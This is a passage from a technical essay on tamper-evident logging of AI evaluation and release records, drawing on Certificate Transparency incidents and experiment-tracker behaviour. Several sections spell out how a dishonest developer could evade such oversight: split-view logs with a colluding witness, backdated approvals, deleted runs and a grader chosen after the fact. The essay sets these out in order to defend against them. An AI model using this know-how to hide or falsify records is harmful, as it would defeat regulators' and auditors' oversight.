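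A developer has an incentive to lie when the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. A log can raise the penalty, since a signed false entry is harder to excuse than an error in a press release. It raises the chance of exposure only if someone can compare the entry with other evidence, such as a transcript, a repeat of the test or a colleague's memory. According to The Decoder, METR wants an independent investigation of an incident to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

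Outsiders seldom get all of that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports unusually deep access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. The public therefore could not compare the company's statements with that evidence, as METR could. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI set the period in scope for the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack as 7 to 13 July. There may be good reasons for such limits, but a developer that expects them has less reason to fear that a false entry will be discovered.

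Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, because an engineer who believes the network is closed will sign without hesitation. It also does little to discourage an entry like "results reviewed, no concerns", which is too vague for later evidence to contradict. Exposure may also come too late to prevent harm. If the developer releases C in March and someone uses it to attack a hospital in April, proof in June that the score was false will help establish who was responsible but will not undo the attack.

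## Keys, outside witnesses and timestamps

A developer that runs its own log can keep two versions of it and show them to different readers, so an entry commits the developer to one version of events only if everyone reads the same log.

Suppose C solved 71 tasks. The developer writes records 1 to 3 as usual and then splits the log into two versions, a fraud called a split view. In the regulator's version, record 4 gives the result as 71, perhaps because the law requires developers to report failed tests. In the version for the auditor, whose report goes to customers, record 4 gives it as 31. From then on the developer adds new records to both versions and signs both roots. The regulator and the auditor each ask for an inclusion proof and get a valid one. Their consistency proofs also verify, because the developer has only added to each version.

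If a developer shows a regulator and an auditor different versions of the log, neither can discover this by questioning the developer more closely. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Think Global, Act Local* that an operator can always maintain a separate version for each client and answer every question about that version honestly. The regulator and the auditor would see the difference as soon as they compared roots, but they would have to know about each other and keep comparing. Plans for web browsers to exchange roots in this way, known as gossip, came to almost nothing.

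Some of the newest tools for AI records do not yet use outside witnesses. *AuditWeave* (2026) presents a record-keeping library for AI-assisted work and lists depositing the library's latest hash with an outside service as future work. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that stores evidence of policy decisions but has no witnesses and no procedure for revoking keys.

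### How a witness countersigns

A log witness is an outside party that remembers the last state of the log it saw and signs a new state only if it extends the old one. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed collecting these signatures before anyone relies on a statement, so that anyone trying to pass off a false version must first show it to outsiders. Their prototype gathered signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds, though an AI developer would more likely have five or ten witnesses.

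The current open rules come from C2SP, a project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software. Its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* works as follows for a witness W1 that last signed the developer's log when it had three records:

1. On the evening of 3 March, the developer signs a short note containing the log's name, its size (six records) and its root.
2. The developer sends W1 the note, the old size of three, and a consistency proof from three records to six.
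3. W1 checks the developer's signature and confirms that three is the last size it signed.
4. W1 checks the proof. If the size has not changed, the root must be identical.
5. W1 saves the new size and root, and only then returns its own signature with the time.

A checker who later receives record 4 also asks for the countersignatures on the root above it and rejects the record if there are too few.

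The order of operations in step 5 matters. If W1 handled two requests at once, it might sign a log of eight records and then overwrite its saved state with the earlier state of six. It could later sign a version of the log with different records 7 and 8.

Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, W1's cosignature means that, at the stated time, the largest consistent version of this log that W1 had observed had this root. W1 cannot rule out versions that nobody showed it. On first contact it has no earlier version to compare, so it signs whatever version it receives. W1 also never reads the records, so it cannot check whether C solved 31 tasks. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness for a log of device software likewise could not determine whether the software was legitimate.

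When a witness refuses to sign, the failed attempt may be valuable evidence. *tlog checkpoint*, the C2SP specification for signed log states (unrelated to model checkpoints), forbids a log from signing two states that no consistency proof can connect. Anyone holding two such signed states can prove that the developer's key signed both. The witness protocol permits witnesses to keep the evidence from a failed attempt but does not require it, so an agreement with an AI developer's witnesses should probably require them to keep and report it.

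### Three signatures out of five

Suppose there are five witnesses and every checker requires three countersignatures. To show the regulator and the auditor different versions of the log, the developer needs three countersignatures on each version. Because there are only five witnesses, at least one would have to sign both.

The developer can do this with one accomplice, W3. It shows the version with 71 to W1, W2 and W3, and the version with 31 to W3, W4 and W5. W3 knowingly signs both. The other four follow the protocol exactly but are deceived, because each sees a log that only ever grows.

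If all five witnesses had already countersigned the version with 71, the honest ones would refuse the other version, and the developer would need three accomplices. But the developer decides which witnesses to contact, so a checker cannot assume that all five have countersigned the version with 71.

Requiring more witness signatures gives better protection against conflicting versions but makes the system somewhat less reliable. If a checker demands *k* signatures out of *n*, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both of two conflicting versions for both to be accepted. The last column assumes that each witness is reachable 90% of the time and that outages are independent.

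| Rule | Witnesses who must sign both versions | Chance of enough signatures on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 59% |

A failed attempt to collect enough signatures usually only delays the developer, who can ask again. Requiring four signatures out of five therefore looks better for safety records than requiring three. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove a similar result, that a client should demand 2*F* + 1 signatures to withstand *F* dishonest witnesses among 3*F* + 1. With one dishonest witness, that means three out of four. Adding a fifth witness without raising the threshold makes the fraud easier, because the two groups of three signers then need to share only one member instead of two.

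The regulator and the auditor can also require signatures from particular witnesses. If both reject any log state that the regulator's own witness hasn't signed, the developer cannot show the auditor a version that conflicts with what that witness has signed.

The developer can still show the auditor an old state of the log. On 10 March, it might present the state from 3 March, with genuine countersignatures, and not mention the later records. The auditor should therefore reject countersignatures more than, say, a day old. The witness protocol has only a placeholder for explaining how monitors, the parties that read a log for suspicious entries, can be sure of getting an up-to-date view. Its editors were still discussing the mechanism in spring 2026. Both checkers must also agree on the log's name and key in advance, because witnesses treat two logs with different names as unrelated.

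The arithmetic assumes five independent witnesses, but software can count them wrongly. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes such a mistake in a library that checks software signatures. Users could require proof from several logs, but the library counted entries instead of operators, so one compromised log could meet the requirement alone. Version 1.2.0 fixed this.

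### The witnesses available in 2026

The specifications for witnessing are further along than the witness networks. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first ready-made production policy for the open-source Sigsum logs. The policy lists two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all have the same parent company, a weakness Rudberg acknowledges.

In April 2026, the Google team that maintains Tessera had test and staging witnesses, and Google described its production witness as still in preparation. The team has also placed 15 purpose-built devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, with custodians around the world. According to transparency.dev, the team is the only "reputational unit" behind these devices, so a cautious checker would count all 15 as one witness. IPng runs witnesses as a courtesy to other developers of tamper-evident logs. Geomys' *The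 Navigli Staging Witness* describes a staging witness that has uptime monitoring but does not page anyone when it fails.

An AI developer could connect a log to several of these witnesses for a trial. But on this evidence, it would struggle to find five that are independent of each other and ready to handle records that a court might examine.

Those records may also have to last for decades, and quantum computers could allow someone to forge old countersignatures. C2SP now recommends a signature type designed to withstand such attacks. Each signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type.

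### Who holds the keys

All of these checks depend on private keys. Syta and colleagues note that thieves have used stolen keys to impersonate websites, spy on users and make malicious software look trustworthy. They also note that some software vendors have accidentally leaked their own keys.

The standard protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key internally and signs files on request without releasing the key, so an intruder who copies the server's disk does not get it. But an intruder who controls the server can use the module to sign the false statement "C solved 31", because the module cannot check whether a statement is true. The developer, which owns the module, can do the same.

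Splitting a key helps against a single insider. The developer could divide the approval key into three shares, any two of which can sign together, and give them to the safety lead, the head of research and a board member. No one could then approve a release alone, and a thief would need to steal two shares. If the developer as a whole is cheating, the split helps only if someone outside the company holds a share that every signature requires. An auditor who held that share could block a release, a responsibility many auditors would not want.

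The evaluation system and the approving officer need separate keys. The evaluation system may sign thousands of results a day without anyone present, so its key has to be available to a running server. The officer signs rarely and can keep a key on a device that needs a PIN and a touch. If they shared one key, any engineer or AI agent with access to the evaluation server could approve a release. C2SP similarly requires an organisation that runs several witnesses with the older signature type to give each its own key, because the signed message does not include the witness's name.

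A borrowed key also makes backdating possible. Suppose the developer releases C on 5 March without any approval. On 10 March a deputy uses the officer's key to sign "I approve release of the model with weight hash 7b1e…, 4 March". The signature verifies because the date is part of the signed text. If approvals are stored as ordinary files, nobody can tell when the deputy signed this one.

A witnessed log reveals the backdating. The approval will appear after all the entries up to 10 March, and the witnesses countersigned the log on 4 March without it. To move the approval earlier, the developer would have to rewrite entries that the witnesses have already seen. But if the developer contacts its witnesses only once a fortnight, it can rearrange everything added since the last countersignature. The interval between countersignatures therefore limits how far an entry can be backdated, and an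 hourly schedule would keep that limit very short.

Someone might also steal the key that signs the log's roots. Syta and colleagues explain that the thief could then show a false log to one chosen victim without the operator's knowledge. A dishonest developer that signed two conflicting roots could therefore blame a thief. One remedy would be a contract or law that makes the developer answerable for everything its key signs until it publicly revokes the key.

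Revocation means announcing that a key is no longer valid, and rotation means replacing keys on a schedule so that a stolen one works only for a limited time. IPng changes the keys of its test witness every year. Revocation and rotation both depend on reliable dates. If a thief took the officer's key on 6 March, an approval that the witnesses had countersigned by 4 March is still valid, but not one that first appears on 8 March, even if its text gives an earlier date.

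Old records must remain checkable after the keys have changed. *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, by the GitHub user mchack-work, describes how verification can otherwise fail. A company ships a device with a proof that relies on one witness, the witness later shuts down, and the company removes it from its list. A customer who then buys the device finds that verification fails, although nothing is wrong with the device. To avoid this, according to Rudberg, Sigsum never alters a published policy and instead issues a new one under a new name. A regulator checking a safety record ten years later would likewise need the list of keys and witnesses that applied when the developer wrote the record.

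### What a timestamp proves

Most timestamp services follow an internet standard called RFC 3161. The developer sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, used to supply signed times from its own log, but Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that users now get them from a separate timestamp authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that will not sign to the new log unless such an authority is available.

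If the authority stamped the hash of the officer's approval at 15:10 on 4 March, the approval existed by then, provided the authority is honest and nobody has stolen its key. A thief with the key could put any date on any document. Countersignatures spread this risk across several witnesses, because each witness signs the time on its own clock. If at most one of three witnesses lies, the middle of the three times falls within the range of the two honest times.

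A timestamp shows only the latest date on which a record could have been made. The officer could have signed the approval on 1 March, before the test began, and had it stamped on 4 March. To show that a record is not older than its stated date, the developer has to include something that nobody could have known earlier. In the officer's approval, the hash of the salted test result does this. In the record that starts the run, the developer could include a signed, dated random value from a public source, such as the Randomness Beacon of NIST, the US standards institute. Even then, somebody could copy results from an earlier run into the new record.

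A timestamp also does not show that a document is the only version. On 3 March the developer could get timestamps for both "31 of 200" and "71 of 200", each with its own random number, and later produce whichever suits it. The authority could not tell that the two versions conflict, because it would see only two meaningless strings.

The alternatives to a single authority have the same two limits, but they rely on different people:

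- **Roughtime** is a protocol for getting the approximate time from several servers. The user sends a random number, and the server signs it together with the time. If the user derives the next number from the previous reply, the signed replies will expose a server whose clock is badly wrong. By sending the hash of a record in place of the random number, a developer could get a timestamp, although the protocol's main purpose is to set computers' clocks.
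- **A public blockchain** is a ledger that thousands of computers copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the records of AI agents in one. A developer could put one root a day in a transaction. Rewriting an old Bitcoin block would take an enormous amount of computing power. Bitcoin's own dates can be off by an hour or two, so they could not settle whether an approval came ten minutes before or after a result.
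- **A newspaper** notice, like those of the time-stamping company Surety, is hard to alter because nobody can recall every copy. With a weekly notice, the test on 3 March and the approval on 4 March would probably share a date. The notice has one advantage over the blockchain, where a developer can post two roots in different transactions and direct each checker to a different one. A single notice in an agreed place gives all readers the same root.

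### Who could witness for AI developers

Rival developers are an obvious choice of witness. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the operators of public certificate logs, who must be independent organisations, could witness one another's logs. Frontier developers have the technical staff for this and a motive to catch a competitor cheating. But they also share some interests, such as avoiding stricter regulation, so a group of witnesses drawn only from rivals would not be very reassuring.

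Auditors already have confidential access and know what the records mean, but the developer often pays them. A government institute has more authority and is less likely to go out of business, but it may come under political pressure, so there is reason to include witnesses from more than one country. Universities have less at stake commercially, although a department that depends on a developer's grants or computing credits has little independence from it. A sensible rule would draw five witnesses from a mix of these groups and require four signatures, including the regulator's.

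Any of these witnesses could tell from the log's size and the time of each request that a developer has just added 40,000 entries in a day instead of its usual 2,000. A rival would gain most from this information, because an auditor or a regulator could usually get it by asking.

The developer can hide the pattern by contacting witnesses at fixed times and adding dummy entries so that every day has the same number of entries. At about 64 bytes of tree per entry, 40,000 dummies would add less than three megabytes a day. But a salted dummy looks like a salted record, so the developer could pass off a failed test as a dummy. To prevent this, auditors would need the right to open any entry that the developer calls a dummy. Contacting witnesses less often would also reveal less, but it would give the developer more time to backdate entries.

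A witness needs very little computing power or storage. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests, checking a consistency proof took about 6 microseconds and signing took about 90. Their signed state is 112 bytes long, so a witness that kept every hourly state of one log for a year would need less than a megabyte, and the C2SP protocol requires it to keep only the latest. Geomys runs its staging witness inside the same program as an existing set of test logs. Staff are the larger expense, because someone has to protect the key, repair the server and decide what to do when a developer submits a log that contradicts the one it submitted an hour earlier.

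## What Certificate Transparency and later public logs have shown

The best-observed public append-only logs record website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives an encryption key and must verify that the key belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. A certificate authority, an organisation the browser trusts, confirms this in a signed file called a certificate. Browsers trust many authorities, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised authority can vouch for a false copy of the bank's site. Like an AI developer, a certificate authority makes claims and also keeps the records behind them.

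### The certificate that DigiNotar had no record of

In June 2011 intruders got into the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The security company Fox-IT investigated and reported that a routine check on 19 July had turned up 128 false certificates (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). DigiNotar revoked these and others it found over the following days. It missed one for google.com, created on 10 July, which its own system had no record of.

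During August, browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, checked with DigiNotar whether that certificate was still valid. Whoever held it could have read those users' email. The fraud became public after a user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome and posted about it in a Google forum.

Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. The intruders had also deleted parts of the log files. An independent auditor had examined DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes its certificate business as effectively closed within days.

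An append-only log on DigiNotar's own servers would have protected the entries in it, but the google.com certificate was never logged. Certificate Transparency addresses this by making an unlogged certificate useless to an attacker.

### From submission to refusal

The original rules date from June 2013 and have the name RFC 6962. For an ordinary certificate, they work like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several public logs.
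2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the draft within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the promises into the final certificate, which the website shows to every browser that connects.
4. The browser checks the promises and refuses the connection if there are too few.
5. Each log adds the draft to its tree and signs a new root.
6. Monitors download the new entries, and website owners look for certificates they never ordered.

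The browser does not wait for step 5, because that would slow down every new website. Under RFC 6962, anyone who has seen a promise can later request an inclusion proof, and a log's failure to supply one is evidence that it broke the promise.

Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, and at least two operators must run those logs. An authority can issue an unlogged certificate without breaking this policy, but Chrome won't accept it, so the authority's customer has paid for a certificate that does not work there. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) does require authorities to log each draft before they issue the certificate, but only since 15 June 2026.

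In practice, the standard that matters is the one browsers enforce. Version 2.0 of the rules, RFC 9162, officially replaced the 2013 original, and in it Laurie and colleagues said they aimed for browsers to eventually refuse every unlogged certificate. But Chrome's policy for log operators tests logs against either the 2013 rules or a newer design, discussed below, not version 2.0.

Only browsers enforce certificate logging. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* points out that an unlogged certificate generally still works on a mail server. Chrome also stops checking whether certificates are logged if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, so that an outdated browser does not lock its user out of new websites.

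### Caught in minutes, missed for months

In 2015 Google noticed that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more using only the public logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec's second audit found more than 2,600 certificates that its first had missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Demands Changes After More Rogue Symantec SSL Certs Found* lists 164 across 76 domains and 2,458 others. Those 2,458 were for domains that nobody had ever registered, according to techpartner.news' *Google tells off Symantec for mishandling digital certs*.

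Symantec told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of harm to anyone. Google demanded that Symantec log all its new certificates starting the following summer. In January 2017 an independent researcher found more improper certificates, and in March Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates. The change was gradual because a sudden ban would have broken many legitimate websites. Chrome rejected the last of the old certificates in October 2018, three years after Sleevi's post.

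The logs were much less use to Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission. Cloudflare took no notice for more than eighteen months, although all twelve were in the public logs, along with odd names such as testssl.finatest.hr and a fictional company called TEST D.D.

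On 1 September 2025, somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News, a discussion site. Two people reported them to Cloudflare over the next two days, but staff misjudged both reports. Cloudflare's team finally responded after Zhang (2025) wrote in *Incident Report*, a message to a public mailing list, that three of the certificates were still valid. After declaring an incident, the team took 15 minutes to compile a first list of nine certificates.

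Cloudflare runs public logs and sells certificate alerts to others, but in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) it wrote, "We failed three times." Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its filters were too weak, so staff would have had to review large numbers of legitimate certificates by hand. Because of that noise, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains.

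Cloudflare also thought it was lucky that the certificates had been logged, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require logging and would have accepted them anyway. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

For a developer's safety log, the Symantec case shows that a public record can expose an incomplete admission very quickly. But the Cloudflare case shows that a record achieves little until somebody reads it, and that even an expert, well-funded and directly affected reader can fail to do so. A regulator with two staff and 40,000 new entries a day to review would probably do worse than Cloudflare did.

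### One wrong bit

On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring found a fault in Yeti2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. The hash of one entry, which came after more than 65 million others, was wrong by a single bit. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) saw no evidence that DigiCert was at fault and mentioned faulty hardware or cosmic rays as possible causes. DigiCert couldn't repair the entry because the signed roots depended on the wrong hash, and finding a certificate that produced that hash was infeasible. Chrome retired the log on 21 July.

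Most website operators did not need to do anything, because their certificates also carried promises from other logs. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) argued at the time that such failures were no cause for worry. More logs have failed since. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) announced the end of further Yeti logs after database failures, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the end of another after unrecoverable errors.

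A developer with a single log of safety records would have no such reserve. It should send each record to at least two logs on separate machines, preferably with different operators, and agree in advance what happens when one fails. Otherwise it could be hard to tell an accident from fraud. A single wrong bit in a hash is easy to recognise as an error, since a real change to a record alters about half the hash's bits. But a flipped bit can also change the contents of an entry, as happened in another DigiCert log in 2023. In the standard encoding of text, the characters 3 and 7 differ by one bit, so such a flip could turn a score of 31 into 71. A developer could also falsely blame a flipped bit for a genuine 71, and only a second copy would disprove the claim.

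### The comparison that never happened

A log's operator can also cheat by showing different users different versions of the log (a split view). The designers expected browsers, websites and monitors to expose this by comparing what they had seen (gossip), but they never settled on a method, and no major browser adopted one. Privacy was one obstacle, because a browser that passes on the promises it has seen from logs also reveals which websites its user has visited. A 2021 draft of version 2.0 by Laurie and colleagues has users treat each log as a trusted third party, even though the tree of hashes was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

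Google does most of this work itself. It tests whether approved logs are append-only and consistent from every point of view. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement From CT Policy* describes a second check, introduced in March 2021, in which Chrome compares the promises its users encounter with the contents of the logs. Until April 2022, Chrome also required one promise from a Google-run log.

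The arrangement has worked fairly well, but it depends heavily on one company that makes the browser, approves the logs and runs some of them. No company has that position in AI, and none has an obvious reason to do the job for its rivals, so a safety log would need log witnesses from the start.

### Cheaper logs

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs at close to seven figures a year. Each six-month section of a log filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload the database, and when the operator slowed them down, they took longer to find bad certificates. Several important logs had also failed to add entries within the promised 24 hours.

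The newer design, called static logs, stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 items each. Any web server can serve these files, and readers can easily copy a whole log. A static log also adds the certificate to its tree before it answers the certificate authority, so it doesn't have to promise to add the certificate later.

According to Google Chrome's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), Chrome began accepting static logs in March 2025, provided that each certificate still had one promise from an older log. In November, DeBlasio's *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement* (2025) proposed dropping that condition because three operators already ran approved static logs. Chrome's 2026 policy does not include the condition. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old logs in December 2025, and according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, it now runs only static logs.

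*Static Certificate Transparency*, from MerkleMap, a company that offers a search service for the logs, calls the change a step backward and disputes Aas's cost figure. It calculates that 20 terabytes of cloud storage costs $27,600 a year and that the whole database should cost at most $200,000. Aas's figure covers running costs at a scale MerkleMap can only estimate from outside, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some of the expense came from how Let's Encrypt built its system.

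A developer's safety log would be tiny by comparison, so ending the 24-hour promise matters more for it than cost does. If the log could accept the result "71 of 200" now and promise to add it to the tree tomorrow, the developer's own evaluation system might hold the only copy of that promise. The developer could then delete both the result and the promise. A log that responds only after adding the entry and collecting countersignatures closes this gap.

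Someone also has to preserve logs after they close. Valsorda (2025), in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*, noted that Google keeps copies of many closed logs, but he did not consider this sustainable forever. He built a prototype for storing them at the Internet Archive. A safety log would need similar archiving plans, especially if the developer went bankrupt.

### Logs for software, messages and AI servers

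Sigstore's public log lets programmers look for software signatures that someone else has made in their name. However, the main tools for installing open-source packages still generally accept software that has no entry in the log, so users can infer very little from a missing entry.

In 2019, the Go programming language's standard tools began comparing the hash of each public package they download with a log that Google runs, and they stop if the hashes differ. The package's author does not submit anything, because the first request for a new version puts its hash in the log. AI developers could make logging automatic in the same way. If the system that runs evaluations wrote an entry whenever someone requested a run, an engineer could not wait for the score before deciding whether to log the run.

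With messaging services, the danger is that the company could swap a user's encryption key for its own and read the conversation. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage now keep tamper-evident records of users' keys, a method known as key transparency. These records hide whose keys they contain, but a phone can check the entries for its user and their contacts. A confidential log can therefore work well if each entry has a known reader whose device checks it.

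Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the closest of these systems to an AI developer's situation. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple keeps a public log of the software its servers may run, and an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove, through hardware attestation, that it runs software from the log. Researchers can inspect that software. The phone does what the browser does for certificates, but it checks only which software is running, not whether the model passed a safety test.

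### Safety records under the same conditions

Certificates are public, since a website shows its certificate to every visitor. Google caught Symantec in minutes because it could read every entry, and most of the surprises in the history of Certificate Transparency were found by people who were free to browse the logs. Nobody can browse a log of salted hashes like this. A checker can verify only the records that a developer reveals, so they can't come across a suspicious one by chance.

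Certificates also have a uniform format, so a program can read the name in each one and compare it with a list. Safety records vary much more, and may be a score, a transcript or a review committee's written reasoning. Developers could agree on a standard cover sheet that lists the hashes of the weights and the evaluation, along with the start time, result, threshold and signer. A program could then flag a release approval that lacks a result for a required evaluation, but it could not judge whether the committee reasoned well.

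Ownership is the hardest condition for a safety log to meet. Google knows which certificates it ordered for google.com, so an unexpected entry is evidence of a problem. If a safety log falsely records that C solved 31 tasks, no outsider can recognize the error, because no outsider knows what the score should be. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have no entries of their own to check. A few others do. An outside evaluator can check the results that the developer attributes to it, an officer can check for approvals signed in their name, and the team that wrote evaluation E can check whether a run used the official version.

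That leaves refusal. Several parties could do for models what the browser does for certificates:

| Party | What it could refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | To run weights whose hash has no logged approval | Some developers own their data centres, and some providers invest in the developers they host |
| Regulator | To permit a release | Covers one jurisdiction and usually acts slowly |
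| Insurer | To cover a model, or to pay a claim | A rich developer can do without insurance |
| Customer | To send data to a model without a logged approval | May have few alternatives that are as capable |

The cloud provider comes closest to the browser's role, because it can check automatically before the model runs. It would need a trustworthy way to hash the weights that its machines load. A regulator could give providers a reason to check by making them liable for running unlogged models, much as browser makers gave certificate authorities a reason to log. A large customer, such as a government department, could write the same condition into its contracts, but it would find refusal harder than a browser does, because a website can replace a failed certificate within minutes, while a hospital that has built its software around one model cannot switch so easily. Refusal can be slow even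 for a browser maker, as when Google took three years to drop Symantec as a certificate authority.

All of these parties act when a developer offers a model to others. If a developer uses C only internally, on its own machines, nobody is in a position to refuse it, as with the mail server that has an unlogged certificate.

Browser makers are trying to remove the separate step of logging. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) sets out a plan in which an authority signs the root of a public tree that may cover millions of certificates. The proof of inclusion in the tree serves as the certificate, so nobody can issue one outside it. Google intends to open the system to more authorities in the third quarter of 2027, and suggests that continuous public monitoring could eventually replace annual audits. An approval for an AI model could work the same way, with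 the inclusion proof serving as the permit that a cloud provider's machines require before they load the weights.

Such a permit would guarantee a log entry for every model that those machines run, but not for every test. An attacker needs a logged certificate to deceive a browser, but the developer can get C released without any record of the run on 1 March, in which C solved 70 tasks. Even if a provider demanded results from a fixed list of evaluations, the developer could still choose which run to report.

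The entry a provider checks is also the easiest for a developer to make public. It could contain the weight hash, the policy version, the list of evaluations, the number of logged runs of each, the approval date and the officer's role. It could often include scores too, since developers already publish many of them. The exercises, the transcripts and the committee's discussion would be published only as salted hashes, with the originals open to authorised checkers. From the public part alone, a journalist could notice that a model had gone on sale without an entry, and the people who wrote E could ask why C's entry lists five runs of their test but only one score.

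## Signed records from experiment tracking

A public log entry that lists weights, evaluations, runs and scores has to draw on the company's internal records, most of which machine-learning teams already keep for their own use. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases give every run an identifier and store its code version, configuration, metrics and checkpoints. Evaluation frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, save a transcript of what the model did on each task. A developer could build signed records from this material without asking its researchers to fill in new forms, but the existing records would not, in their usual state, convince anyone who distrusted the developer.

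### How a run disappears

Suppose a tracker holds the run of 1 March, in which C solved 70 tasks, and an engineer deletes it the next day. Weights & Biases lets users delete a run and its attached files. According to Weights & Biases' *Recover deleted runs*, users can restore a run only within seven days, so they can't restore this one after 9 March. Databricks, which hosts MLflow for its customers, keeps deleted runs for 30 days, so an auditor who arrives in June can't recover the run from either service.

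An employee might give the auditor the run's identifier. On Databricks this would help little, because *Restore Run* lists the same error for a run that never existed and one that was permanently deleted. Weights & Biases does not allow reuse of a deleted run's identifier, so the auditor could try to create a run with that identifier. If the attempt failed, that would show that a run had once existed, but not what it scored.

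A developer that runs its own MLflow server also controls the database behind it. The blogger claudia explains that deleting a run normally only marks it as deleted. An administrator can remove it permanently with MLflow's clean-up command or by deleting the database rows directly, and a forum thread, *how do you permanently delete an experiment in mlflow*, gives instructions for both. Anyone with direct access to the database can also change a recorded value, for example from 71 to 31.

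These features make sense for a research tool, since teams produce thousands of failed runs and storage costs money. But *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) notes that trackers typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, which makes them a poor basis for trust. The developer can keep its tracker and fix this by hashing each run's data as the run happens and putting the hashes in a witnessed log. If a run is later deleted, its hash will remain in the log, and the developer will be unable to produce the data that matches it.

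### One run, two records

A record that the developer writes after the run can describe whichever version of events turned out best. The evaluation system should therefore write one record before the first task and another after the last. For C's run on 3 March, they would contain these fields:

| Field | What it covers | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | The files that make up C | While the server loads them |
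| System prompt and scaffold | C's standing instructions, and the program that gives it tools | Before the first task |
| Test code and data | The 200 exercises and the software that runs them | Before the first task |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, length limits and attempts per task | Before the first task |
| Grader version | The program or model that decides whether C solved a task | Before the first task |
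| Transcript hash | Everything C wrote and did | As each task ends |
| Score | 31 solved, 200 attempted | When the grader finishes |
| Signer | The evaluation system's key | On both records |
| Link to the approval | The hash of the result, inside the officer's signed statement | When the officer signs |

The log has to accept the first record before the evaluation system gives C any tasks. If the developer then dislikes the result and discards it, the log contains a start record but no result. Runs sometimes crash, so a missing result doesn't prove fraud, but the developer should have to log an explanation and keep the unfinished transcripts. Otherwise, it could stop a run after C had solved 45 of the first 80 tasks and blame a hardware fault.

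Changing several of the other fields could change the score even if the weights stay the same. A model that can write only short answers may reach the length limit halfway through a break-in. A developer that chooses the grader after reading the transcripts can try stricter ones until the score drops below 50. If the grader really is faulty and the developer has to score the run again, it should add a new score that refers to the old one and leave both in the log.

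The weight hash has a subtler timing problem. If a program hashes a file at 9:00 and the server loads it at 9:05, someone can swap the file in between. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by hashing each file while reading it into memory, so that the program uses exactly the data it hashed. It also rejects decimal fractions in records, because two computers may round them differently. "31 of 200" is therefore a better entry than "0.155", and it also shows how many tasks C attempted.

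For the transcripts, the evaluation system can hash each of the 200 separately and combine the hashes in a tree. The developer can then open the transcript of one task to an auditor with a proof of eight hashes, or 256 bytes, and keep the other 199 closed. As with other safety records, fields with few possible values, such as the sampling settings, need a salt. An IETF draft on verifiable agent conversations proposes a common format for signed transcripts, with separate entries for an agent's reasoning and other events. (The IETF is the body that writes the internet's technical standards.)

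The officer can give approval by signing a form with the result's hash already filled in, which takes hardly more effort than writing "go ahead" in an email.

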